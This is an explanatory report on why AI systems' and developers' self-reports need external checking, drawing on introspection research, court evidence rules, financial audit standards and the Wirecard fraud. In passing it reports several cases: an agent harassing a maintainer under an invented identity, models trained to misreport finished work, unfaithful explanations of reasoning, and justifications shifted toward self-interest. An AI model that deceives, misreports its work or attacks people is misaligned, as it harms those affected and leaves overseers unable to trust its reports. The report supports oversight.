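# Self-Reporting and External Checking in AI Accountability

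## Accountability, self-reports and external checks

A self-report is a statement by a party about its own conduct, reasons or sources. An AI system can explain how it reached an answer and name the documents it used, and the company that built it can publish a description of how it behaves in general. Customers, courts and regulators use both kinds of report to decide whether a system did its job and who should answer if it did not. But the reporting party controls what goes into the report. An external check tests a self-report against evidence that the reporting party did not produce and cannot alter, such as a log that someone else keeps.

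Most of the systems in question run on language models, which are programs that take in text and calculate what piece of text should come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The model adds that piece and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, run programs or send messages. When someone asks an agent to explain its work, it produces the explanation through the same process that produced the work. The explanation may be accurate, but unlike a flight recorder's data, which is tied by design to the aircraft's movements, it is not guaranteed to match what happened inside the program.

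### Actor and forum

Much recent writing on AI accountability starts from a narrow definition that Mark Bovens set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to establish whether European Union officials were accountable to anyone. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an audit office can expose waste but usually has to leave it to parliament to act.

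Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because they distinguish being held to account from providing information. Transparency alone is not accountability for a similar reason. A company that publishes a safety document has informed the public, but no particular forum has to read the document, question it or judge it. The early history of the word also involves both an account and a check. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents assessed and listed the possessions in the Domesday Books.

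In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) observes that the party carrying out a delegated task knows about the task, while the forum can often learn the details only if that party cooperates. In those cases, the forum relies on the party it is judging for evidence.

### A language model in the actor's place

A model can fill part of the actor's role by producing explanations on request and answering follow-up questions, but it does not fit the part that involves facing consequences. Nobody can sue a model or send it to prison, and Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that better engineering or regulation will not change this, because AI systems lack capacities that accountability presupposes in whoever bears it. Developers can retrain a model or withdraw it, and Kun treats such updates as the real purpose of the process. But consequences in Bovens's sense also work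 in advance, since an official who expects a bad judgement from parliament may change a policy beforehand. It is much less clear whether the prospect of a penalty would steer an AI agent in the same way.

Courts and legislatures have so far looked to the people and companies behind AI systems, rather than the systems themselves, for accountability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt that a traveller could buy a ticket after a death in the family and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered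 the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused a harm autonomously, although they may still contest causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable.

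*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, objects to laws in four US states that rule out legal personhood for AI. It argues that an agent that owned assets might respond to fines without being conscious, much as corporations do. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that personhood for today's leading systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. The dispute matters a great deal for who pays when something goes wrong, but less for whether to believe a model's report, because courts and auditors test the statements of people and corporations even though both are already legal persons.

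For now, a model's self-report is best treated as evidence about the model and the people answerable for it: the developer that trained it, the business that deployed it, and perhaps the employee who approved its output. This use of the report fails when nobody can find those people. Nguyen and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and an incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked a software project's maintainer who had rejected its proposed code change. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the agent was the only actor anyone could point to. Even a full and honest explanation from the agent would have left the maintainer with no one to hold accountable.

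### Two hundred invoices

A short report can require a lot of its reader, even for an ordinary office task. Suppose a company's finance department gives an AI agent 200 supplier invoices and access to the folders of delivery notes and contracts, and asks which invoices it should pay. The agent returns half a page, reporting that it matched each invoice to a delivery note. One invoice is in dispute because the supplier charged more than the order stated. The agent recommends paying it and cites a clause of the supply contract that permits price increases.

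A manager who reads only the half page has to take on trust:

- that the agent opened all 200 invoices, and did not check some of them and assume the rest
- that a delivery note exists for each invoice and covers the same goods in the same quantities
- that "matched" means what the manager thinks it means, for instance a comparison of quantities line by line and not just the same order number on both documents
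- that the agent reported every discrepancy it came across
- that the contract exists, applies to this order and was in force on the date of the invoice
- that the clause permits an increase of this size
- that the agent recommended payment because of the clause, and did not settle on payment first and find a clause afterwards
- that the agent is as reliable at this kind of work as its developer has stated.

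Each of these is a plausible point of failure, and most would also arise in a human clerk's report. Some are harder to check than others. Anyone with the contract can read the clause, but no document in the company's files records why the agent recommended payment.

### Three kinds of self-report

The manager is relying on three self-reports: the model's account of its reasoning, the model's account of its sources, and the developer's account of the system.

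The account of reasoning covers what the agent did and why. Part of it may be a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. In the invoice review, this might list the quantities on an invoice, the quantities on the delivery note, and the result of comparing them. A chain of thought can help produce the answer because each new piece of text depends on the text before it. But the model also does a lot of calculation that never appears as text, so the written steps may not be the ones that determined the answer. The other part is the explanation that the model gives afterwards, such as the half page on the manager's desk.

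An account of reasoning is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, and plausible if it sounds convincing to the reader. Suppose the agent approved an invoice because the supplier's name appeared among earlier approvals, but wrote that the quantities agreed. Even if the quantities do agree and the recommendation is correct, the account is unfaithful, because the quantities played no part in the decision. The manager will now expect the agent to notice when the same supplier delivers ten crates and bills for twelve, and it will not. A faithful account would have sounded less convincing but been far more useful, because the manager would have known that the agent did not rely on the quantities.

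The account of sources raises two separate questions, which are whether the cited source supports the claim (citation support) and whether the model drew on that source in producing the claim (citation use). The contract clause could fully support the recommendation without having influenced it. Support can fail plainly, as in the Moffatt case, where the chatbot's answer linked to an Air Canada page on bereavement travel that contradicted it. Air Canada made a related mistake in its defence when it relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, without supplying the relevant part. The Civil Resolution Tribunal held that asserting a contract's terms is not enough when a party could have produced the contract.

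The developer's account is what a company publishes about its own system. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports and system cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and known faults at release. The developer is a legal person with money and a reputation to lose, so it easily fits Bovens's idea of an actor. Its account is also much more general than the model's. Suppose the developer accurately reports that its agent matches documents correctly 99% of the time, and the manager's invoices resemble the ones in the developer's tests. The manager should then expect about two mistakes in a batch of 200, but can't tell from the figure which two invoices are affected.

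### What makes a check independent

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. They distinguish internal audits, which an organisation's own staff carry out, from external ones, and note that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. In this report, independence means the degree to which a checker's evidence, errors and incentives are separate from those of the party checked, so it depends on more than who employs the auditor.

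A checker can be separate from an AI agent in its evidence, its likely mistakes or its incentives, and can have one of these without another. Suppose an agent processes a batch of invoices and summarizes its work for a manager. If the manager asks the agent whether it is sure, the answer is another self-report. A second copy of the same model can reread the original invoices instead of relying on the summary, but it may well misread a blurred scan in the same way. A clerk who picks 20 invoices at random and telephones the warehouse about each has separate evidence and will probably make different mistakes. But the clerk may have a reason to overlook problems if a bonus depends on clearing the whole batch by Friday. Delivery notes count as outside evidence only while the agent has no permission to edit the folder that holds them.

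An independent check is also not necessarily thorough. If 10 of the 200 matches are wrong, a random sample of 20 will miss all ten about a third of the time.

### The argument in premises

The case for external checking is short enough to set out in full:

1. A forum cannot judge an actor's conduct without an account of it.
2. An account can be wrong, through ignorance, error or incentive.
3. The account alone does not show which accounts are wrong.
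4. A forum therefore needs evidence from outside the reporter before it relies on an account.

Similarly, financial auditors must obtain signed statements from a company's management but are not allowed to rely on those statements alone.

The first premise would be false if forums judged just as well from results alone, for instance by having staff redo the matching and never reading the agent's report.

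Under the second premise, a self-report can be wrong because of ignorance, error or incentive. The reporter may lack the facts. A model may have no access to the calculations that produced its answer, and a developer may not know how customers use its product. A company with something to sell has an obvious incentive to report favourably. A model's incentive comes from training. If the people or programs that scored its answers gave higher marks to reports of finished work, the model will make such reports more often, whether or not it finishes the work. To show that the premise does not hold for a particular reporter, someone would need a record of accurate reports on similar questions, made under conditions that favoured a false answer, with errors too rare to matter. Building that record would take outside evidence, but once it existed, a forum could reasonably check much less.

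The third premise covers only wrong accounts whose errors are not evident from the text. It excludes, for example, a report that claims 200 matches but lists 198. The premise would fail if false accounts carried some reliable mark, perhaps a stated confidence that dropped whenever the account was wrong, so that a reader or a program could sort the false from the true using the text alone. The sorting would have to keep working on new models and new kinds of task, and after developers had begun training models against it.

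Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, give a reason to resist the remaining step, to the conclusion. They propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" and argue, drawing on Bovens, that a forum judges an actor's explanation and not the hidden process behind it. On this view, a justification that a model composed after the fact would still reveal its priorities. To test this, they trained three fairly small models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, using either the original rules or versions rewritten to favour self-interest. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether a digital assistant should tell its user's partner about a secret debt. The rewritten rules shifted the models' justifications from complying with safety rules towards self-interest, though standing instructions at the start of a conversation could override the shift.

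So justifications can carry information even when nobody has shown that they are faithful. But Nguyen and colleagues could trace them back to the training rules because they had chosen those rules themselves, so they were relying on knowledge from outside the models' text. Their approach would be stronger evidence against the conclusion if a forum that knew nothing about the training could recover the rules from the justifications alone. The approach also suits questions about a model's priorities better than questions about its actions. A justification may well show that a model ranks loyalty above candour, but the manager with 200 invoices mostly wants to know whether the agent opened the files.

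## How people's own accounts are tested in psychology and in court

Psychologists and courts were testing people's accounts of themselves long before language models existed. Psychologists mostly wanted to know whether an honest person can say why they made a choice. Courts have that problem too, and they also have to deal with witnesses who know what happened but don't want to say.

### Reasons for choosing stockings

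To test whether someone's stated reason is the real one, an experimenter has to know the real one already. The usual method is to vary one feature of a situation, see whether people's behaviour varies with it, and then ask them what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and added several of their own.

In the best known of these studies, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, so position must have influenced many of the choices. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident while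 trying to manipulate the smell of the stockings. They could only guess at its cause, perhaps shoppers' habit of looking at everything before choosing.

They were more confident about where the stated reasons came from. They argued that people explaining a choice often rely on general ideas about what causes what and report a cause that seems plausible, without consulting any memory of making the choice. Another of their experiments supports this well. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some of the copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. Since the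 students who had read the description gave nearly the same wrong answer as those who were guessing, their answer probably did not come from the experience of reading it.

On this view, people are often right about their reasons because the real cause is often the obvious one. An outsider would identify it the same way, so a forum that asks people for their reasons may learn nothing it could not have guessed.

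The experiments do not show how often people's everyday explanations are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson said they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. The stockings study is also limited in a way that matters for accountability, because it shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of the 52 it influenced.

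### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, tested individuals' accounts of their own choices. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

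Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports are counted. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked less alike. Lead researcher Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were afraid to say so. When the same researchers switched samples of jam and tea, participants also detected no more than a third of the switches.

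Participants who missed the switch explained the choice anyway, and some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the speaker had never made. This directly supports the premise that an account alone does not show whether it is wrong. The explanations did contain faint signs of the switch. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but in only 5% of those reports, and a few described the face they had originally picked.

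### When people's accounts are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the inaccurate reports came from asking the wrong questions. In their model, people can report what they are attending to during a task because that information is in short-term memory and they only have to put it into words. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer. The shoppers had presumably not been attending to position, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to report it.

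The timing and form of a question therefore matter a great deal. Ericsson and Simon distinguished thinking aloud during a task from looking back on it afterwards. They also distinguished a question about one particular attempt from a general question asked after many attempts, such as "How did you do these tasks?" The general question forces people to piece together a summary from whatever they happen to recall. In one of their examples, a researcher asks someone who has solved a problem whether they broke it into smaller goals. A "yes" proves little, because the person could easily say it without remembering anything. But if the person immediately describes specific goals that suit the problem and agree with other evidence about how they solved it, the answer is hard to explain except by memory. Even then, Ericsson and Simon treated the report as data to explain, like a record of eye movements,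 and did not assume it was true.

Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment but had an expert interviewer help participants describe some of their choices. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80% of cases. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right guidance. The improvement is large, but it may partly reflect memory, because someone who has spent several minutes describing a choice is likely to remember the chosen face better. Participants could also recognise the wrong photograph without knowing why they had preferred the other.

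The dispute continues in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), which argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study misidentify what introspection should be expected to reveal. Most of the replies, however, hold that people can explain themselves accurately only under certain conditions, so they do not restore a general presumption of accuracy. Thinking aloud is the best-supported form of self-report, but Ericsson and Simon trusted it because of a theory of human short-term memory. Experiments on models' explanations have to establish separately whether anything similar holds for a model's chain of thought.

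### What a court does with a statement

Courts rely on rules about who may testify, under what conditions, and what other evidence the parties must produce, because they usually cannot rerun an event with one feature changed. The details here are from US federal courts.

A witness must swear or affirm that they will tell the truth. A witness who lies under oath about something material commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. The threat of prison discourages lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes like that of the shoppers, who would have sworn in good faith that position had not influenced them.

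An ordinary witness must also have personal knowledge of the matter. A finance clerk who testifies that the warehouse received twelve crates must have seen them arrive. Otherwise, the company has to call someone who did or produce an acceptable record. Expert witnesses may give opinions about things they did not see, but the judge first has to find their methods reliable.

Then the other side's lawyer cross-examines. The lawyer can ask leading questions, ask what the witness was able to see, bring up a payment or a grudge, and read out an earlier statement that conflicts with the testimony. The lawyer gains by finding a fault, which provides some of the independence that a friendly interview lacks. Cross-examination works best when the witness is hiding something or has not thought the story through, and is much weaker when the witness is sincere but mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson in effect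 cross-examined their shoppers by asking whether position had affected their choices, and the shoppers confidently denied it. The pattern of other people's choices showed that they were mistaken.

### Statements made outside the courtroom

Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the current hearing that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the person who made it is not there to be cross-examined. An expert witness cannot simply repeat the statement in that person's place. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses when a forensic expert told the jury what an absent analyst had reported about a drug test.

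Courts make an exception to the hearsay rule for routine business records, which they admit even when the author is absent, because a business needs accurate records to operate. The Supreme Court limited this exception in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a case about an accident at a railway crossing. The train's engineer had given the railroad a statement two days after the accident and died before the trial. The railroad could not use the statement as a business record, because such statements were used mainly in litigation, not in running trains. A log that software writes each time an agent opens a file differs in much the same way from an explanation that the agent writes after someone complains.

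Courts also treat a party's own words differently depending on who offers them as evidence. If a company admits in an email that its product failed, an opponent may use the email against it. The company generally cannot offer its own email saying that the product worked, and has to send someone to testify instead.

A recent change shows that cross-examination is the safeguard the rule-makers value most. Under the old rule, a witness's earlier statement that contradicted their testimony counted as evidence of the facts only if they had made it under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding. Otherwise it could only damage their credibility. In April, the Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment, effective 1 December 2026, that removes this condition but still requires that the witness testify and be available for cross-examination about the earlier statement.

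In a civil case, each side can also demand relevant records from the other, including damaging ones, and a judge can penalise a party that withholds or destroys them. The questioner can then compare the testimony with the records. This disclosure is still partly a self-report, because each party searches its own files and decides what is relevant.

### Why a confession is not enough

Federal courts require independent evidence to support a confession, even though confessions seem the safest self-reports to believe because the speaker has every reason not to make them. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), a businessman admitted to investigators that he had paid a government employee. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors need substantial independent evidence that such an admission is trustworthy, although that evidence need not prove the crime by itself. In *Smith v. United States* (1954),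 a tax case decided the same day, the government relied on a taxpayer's signed statement of his net worth. The Court applied the same requirement, explaining that it guards against convictions based on untrue confessions and makes police investigate beyond the words of the accused.

False confessions are common enough to justify checking confessions. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counted 375 DNA exonerations in the United States from 1989 to 2020, and 29% of them involved a false confession. In the National Registry of Exonerations, which also includes cases without DNA evidence, the share is roughly one in eight. Both figures are shares of known wrongful convictions, so they don't show how often confessions are false, which nobody can measure directly.

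Corroboration can also fail, because details that seem to confirm a confession may have come from the investigators. In *The Substance of False Confessions*, Brandon Garrett (2010) examined the first 40 DNA exonerations that involved confessions and found that nearly all the confessions contained accurate details of the crime. Innocent people could not have known these details, so the police had probably disclosed them, often through their questions. A question to a model can also supply the details that appear in its answer. If a manager asks an agent why it skipped invoice 143, an apology that repeats the fault and the invoice number is not evidence that the agent skipped anything, because both were in the question.

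### The proposed rule for machine evidence

US courts already receive AI output as evidence, such as a facial recognition program's match between a suspect and a photograph. If a human expert relies on the program, the judge examines the program's reliability under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. But a party might instead offer the result through a witness who only ran the program. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, doubts that the hearsay rule would help, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

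The committee has responded by proposing Rule 707. The revised draft, from May 2026, covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system produced the result. The opponent would also get notice beforehand to have a fair chance to respond.

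The draft's explanatory note lists questions for the judge, and most of them concern evidence from outside the system:

- whether someone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
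- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works.

The note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been established. A party may overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by producing evidence of a low error rate, such as validation studies. The note describes no similar way for a fluent explanation from the system to make up for a lack of such evidence.

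The proposed rule is not in force and may never be. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee decided on 7 May 2026 to study it further. Some commenters thought the rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already arising, especially in criminal cases. Most objected that the original phrase "machine-generated" was too broad, and the revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a session with technical experts for 15 October, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's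 AI rules project.

Even if the rule passed, it would probably not cover many of a model's reports about its own work. An agent's statement that it opened all 200 invoices resembles one that an office clerk could make without being an expert. The hearsay rule does not obviously cover the agent's statement either, since it defines a statement as a person's assertion. That leaves an older requirement to show that a process produces accurate results, which the committee considers much easier to meet than Rule 702's reliability standard.

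### Questioning a model

A model can repeat a decision with no memory of having made it before, which a human witness cannot do. Suppose the manager suspects that the agent recommended paying the disputed invoice because of the supplier's name rather than the contract clause it cited. She can give the same agent the same invoice under another supplier's name, then restore the name and remove the clause, and run each version fifty times. If the recommendation changes with the name but not when the clause is removed, the agent's explanation is doubtful. The manager can run this test on one model with one invoice. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare choices across a group because a shopper sent back to choose again would remember the first choice.

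She has to start each run in a new conversation. If she continues the original one, the agent's next answer depends partly on its last, and it may repeat the same account. Fifty new runs show only how the model tends to behave on this invoice, and they aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence. She needs a log to find out whether the agent opened the delivery note last Tuesday.

The personal knowledge requirement applies in part to AI agents. If a log shows that the agent opened the contract, the agent at least had access to the clause, whereas a statement about what such contracts usually say may come from training alone. It is harder to say what would count as an agent's personal knowledge of its own reasoning.

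There is no good reason to expect an oath to work on an AI agent as it does on a witness who fears prison for perjury. A manager can tell an agent to answer under penalty of perjury, and this may change its answer, as any instruction may. When a chatbot invents a case and a lawyer cites it in a filing, the judge sanctions the lawyer who signed it.

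## How financial audits test what management says

Under paragraph 4 of International Standard on Auditing 580, a signed statement by a company's managers, called a written representation, is necessary evidence for an audit but never sufficient on its own for any matter it covers. Even if the auditor finds the statement reliable, they must collect as much other evidence as they would without it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standard, and national bodies adopt it with small changes. The Irish version is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580 Written Representations* (2018).

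Auditors question the same managers every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, while courts usually hear from witnesses after something has gone wrong. The managers also know the business much better than the auditors do. The auditing profession has therefore had to work out in some detail what self-reports are useful for.

### The representation letter

XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011), the version from New Zealand's External Reporting Board, includes a sample letter for directors to sign. In it, they confirm that they have:

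- fulfilled their responsibility for preparing the financial statements, which present the company's position fairly
- given the auditor all the relevant information they know of, and unrestricted access to staff
- recorded every transaction
- disclosed any fraud or suspected fraud involving management, and any allegations of fraud from employees, analysts or regulators
- disclosed known or suspected breaches of the law
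- attached a list of the errors they left uncorrected, which are too small to matter even when added together.

The directors may add that the statements in the letter are true to the best of their knowledge and belief. The letter must cover every period in the auditor's report, including years before the current managers arrived.

An auditor can check much of this against other evidence, but cannot tell from the files alone whether managers have handed over everything relevant. A contract left out of the files leaves no trace in them. IAASA says this is why the auditor has to ask. The manager with 200 invoices has the same difficulty when her agent reports a single discrepancy. She can check that one, but she can't tell from the report whether the agent left any out. Asking the agent whether it found others would not prove that the report is complete, but it would at least produce a definite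 statement that later evidence could contradict.

A written request may also make managers think harder before they answer, and a refusal or a change to the wording can alert the auditor to a problem. Auditors also need management's word on its intentions. If the value of an investment in the accounts depends on what the company plans to do with it, the auditor may need a statement of those plans to gather enough evidence, but cannot rely on the statement alone.

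### Refusals and unreliable statements

When a representation conflicts with other evidence, the auditor has to investigate. If the conflict remains, the auditor must reconsider the managers' competence and integrity, and how far to trust everything else they have supplied, including ledgers, minutes and spreadsheets. A manager could sensibly treat an AI agent the same way. If the agent reports opening an invoice but the log shows it didn't, she has reason to doubt the other 199 matches it reported.

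When managers refuse to give a representation, the auditor must discuss it with them, reassess their integrity and consider how the refusal affects the audit opinion. Two representations are essential. Managers must confirm that they have prepared the financial statements properly, and that they have given the auditor all relevant information and recorded every transaction. If they withhold either representation, or if the auditor doubts their integrity too much to rely on these two, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means reporting that there is not enough evidence to form one. XRB explains that the auditor cannot limit the disclaimer to a few figures because the effects could reach any part of the accounts. In serious cases the auditor may resign, if the law allows it.

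Admitting a gap does not count as a refusal. In one of XRB's examples, managers state that they have provided all the relevant information except records destroyed in a fire. The auditor can treat this statement as reliable and then consider how much the lost records matter. An agent makes a similar admission when it reports that it could not open 12 of the 200 files, and the manager can have someone check those 12.

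### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors also need rules for choosing among the other evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets them out in PCAOB's *AS 1105*. The international equivalent, which Ireland has adopted as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023), contains a very similar ranking:

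- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over how staff prepare and store it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly, for instance by watching staff apply a control, is more reliable than asking someone about it.
- Documents are more reliable than spoken statements. Minutes that someone took during a meeting are better than a later recollection of it.
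- Original documents are more reliable than copies and scans.

By this ranking, the agent's half-page report is weak evidence, because the agent is the party under examination and wrote the report after the work was done. The file server's automatic log is better evidence, and a statement from the supplier is better still for establishing what the supplier delivered and billed.

The ranking has exceptions. An outside source may not know the facts, and an outside expert hired by the company may lack objectivity. Direct observation covers only the time the auditor is watching, and staff who know they are being watched may follow a procedure more carefully than usual.

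Auditors question managers and staff throughout an audit, but the answers have limited use. Under the PCAOB's standard, questioning company personnel is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. Under the international standard, questioning may reveal an error in the accounts but ordinarily cannot show that there is none. Courts make a similar distinction between a company's damaging emails and its favourable ones.

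Both standards state that more evidence may not make up for poor quality, so an auditor gains little by hearing the same assurance from five people in one department.

The evidence also has to suit the error the auditor is looking for. If an auditor suspects that a company is hiding debts to suppliers, checking the debts in the ledger won't find them, because hidden debts aren't recorded there. IAASA suggests looking at payments the company made after the year ended, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and goods received without a matching invoice. Similarly, if the manager rechecks only the discrepancies her agent reported, she will find false alarms but none of the discrepancies it missed. To find those, she has to sample from the invoices the agent passed.

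### Outside information that passes through the company

When a company's finance department forwards a bank statement to the auditor as a PDF, someone may have edited it first. A recent addition to AS 1105 covers electronic information that comes from outside a company but reaches the auditor through it. The auditor must understand where the company got the information and how the company stored and processed it. The auditor must then either test whether the company changed the information or test the controls that should have prevented changes. The requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

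The international rules may soon become stricter as well. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to its standard on audit evidence, with comments due by 15 December 2026. According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, where they now only have to consider it. They would look at whichever of five attributes matter in the circumstances: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The proposal would also delete a phrase about accepting records and documents as genuine. Auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every document, a requirement that would make most audits prohibitively expensive.

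### Confirming a bank balance

Cash in a bank is one of the easiest figures in a company's accounts to check, because the bank keeps its own record of the balance. PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires auditors to confirm cash with whoever holds it or to get direct access to the holder's records. For a company that reports €50 million in an account, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

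1. The auditor chooses which accounts to confirm, using what they know of how the company manages its cash. The company does not choose.
2. The auditor identifies someone at the bank who knows the balance, checks the address, and considers whether that person has any reason to give a false answer.
3. The auditor writes the request. It can state the €50 million and ask the bank to agree, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence, because the bank has to look up the balance, but fewer recipients reply.
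4. The auditor sends the request directly to the bank, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. They may use an electronic service between them, provided that its security works and the company cannot override it.
5. The auditor looks for signs that someone intercepted or altered the exchange, such as a reply from a different address, a missing signature, or no copy of the original request.
6. The auditor compares the reply with the company's figure. A difference may point to an error in the accounts, a weakness in the company's controls, or both.
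7. If no reply comes, the auditor follows up. A spoken answer counts as no reply. If the bank sends its answer to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to send it again directly.
8. If that fails, the auditor looks for other evidence, for instance by viewing the account on the bank's own secure website.

Most of these steps keep the company out of the exchange, because the bank's knowledge is of little use if the company can choose the question, supply the address or handle the reply. Some auditors have still failed to keep control of the process. When the PCAOB replaced its old confirmation standard, it cited continuing problems found in its inspections and enforcement cases over such failures (Federal Register, 2023).

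### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the country's leading stock index. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. In an escrow account, a third party holds money on behalf of others, and in this case the third party was a trustee. Wirecard's former management said the company used the accounts to settle payments with partners in countries where it had no licence.

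The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard for a decade and gave it a clean opinion every year. Presumably, Wirecard's managers also signed a representation letter each year. Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion at the Singapore bank OCBC. *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, in The Irish Times, reports that EY did not ask OCBC directly whether it held the money from 2016 to 2018, according to people with first-hand knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times. EY relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

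The trustee was outside the company, but its word was not independent evidence because it was only another party describing what the bank supposedly held. The Irish Times (2023) reported that a statement by the trustee firm's director nearly exposed the truth in March 2016, because the people involved in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate. Wirecard managers rushed to explain the statement, and the trustee then confirmed to EY that he held the cash. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws, but under the US procedure, an auditor who cannot get an answer from a bank has to find other reliable evidence of the balance.

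In 2019, after journalists and investors repeatedly questioned Wirecard's accounts, the accounting firm KPMG began a special audit. NZ Herald reported that KPMG never received bank statements to prove payments of about €1 billion into the escrow accounts, and could not conclusively assess the reliability of the bank confirmations that EY had received. KPMG also asked Wirecard's management for a final declaration of completeness, similar to the statement in a representation letter that managers have handed over everything relevant. Geoffrey Smith, writing for Investing.com, reported that management had not provided it when the investigation ended on 27 April 2020.

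Wirecard (2020) described the same investigation very differently in a stock exchange announcement the next morning, stating that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. This was misleading because KPMG had not received the evidence it needed. An investor who read only Wirecard's summary could not have known this.

Some of the documents that investigators received were false. KPMG asked to see the authorisation for a €50 million payment that supposedly came from one of the escrow accounts. The Irish Times (2022) reported that Wirecard's former head of accounting later admitted to forging documents but denied involvement in the wider fraud.

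By then Wirecard was claiming that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 the banks told EY that the paperwork it had seen was spurious. One of them said publicly that Wirecard was "not even a depositor" (Fortune, 2020). OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account with the bank, according to a separate Fortune report (2020).

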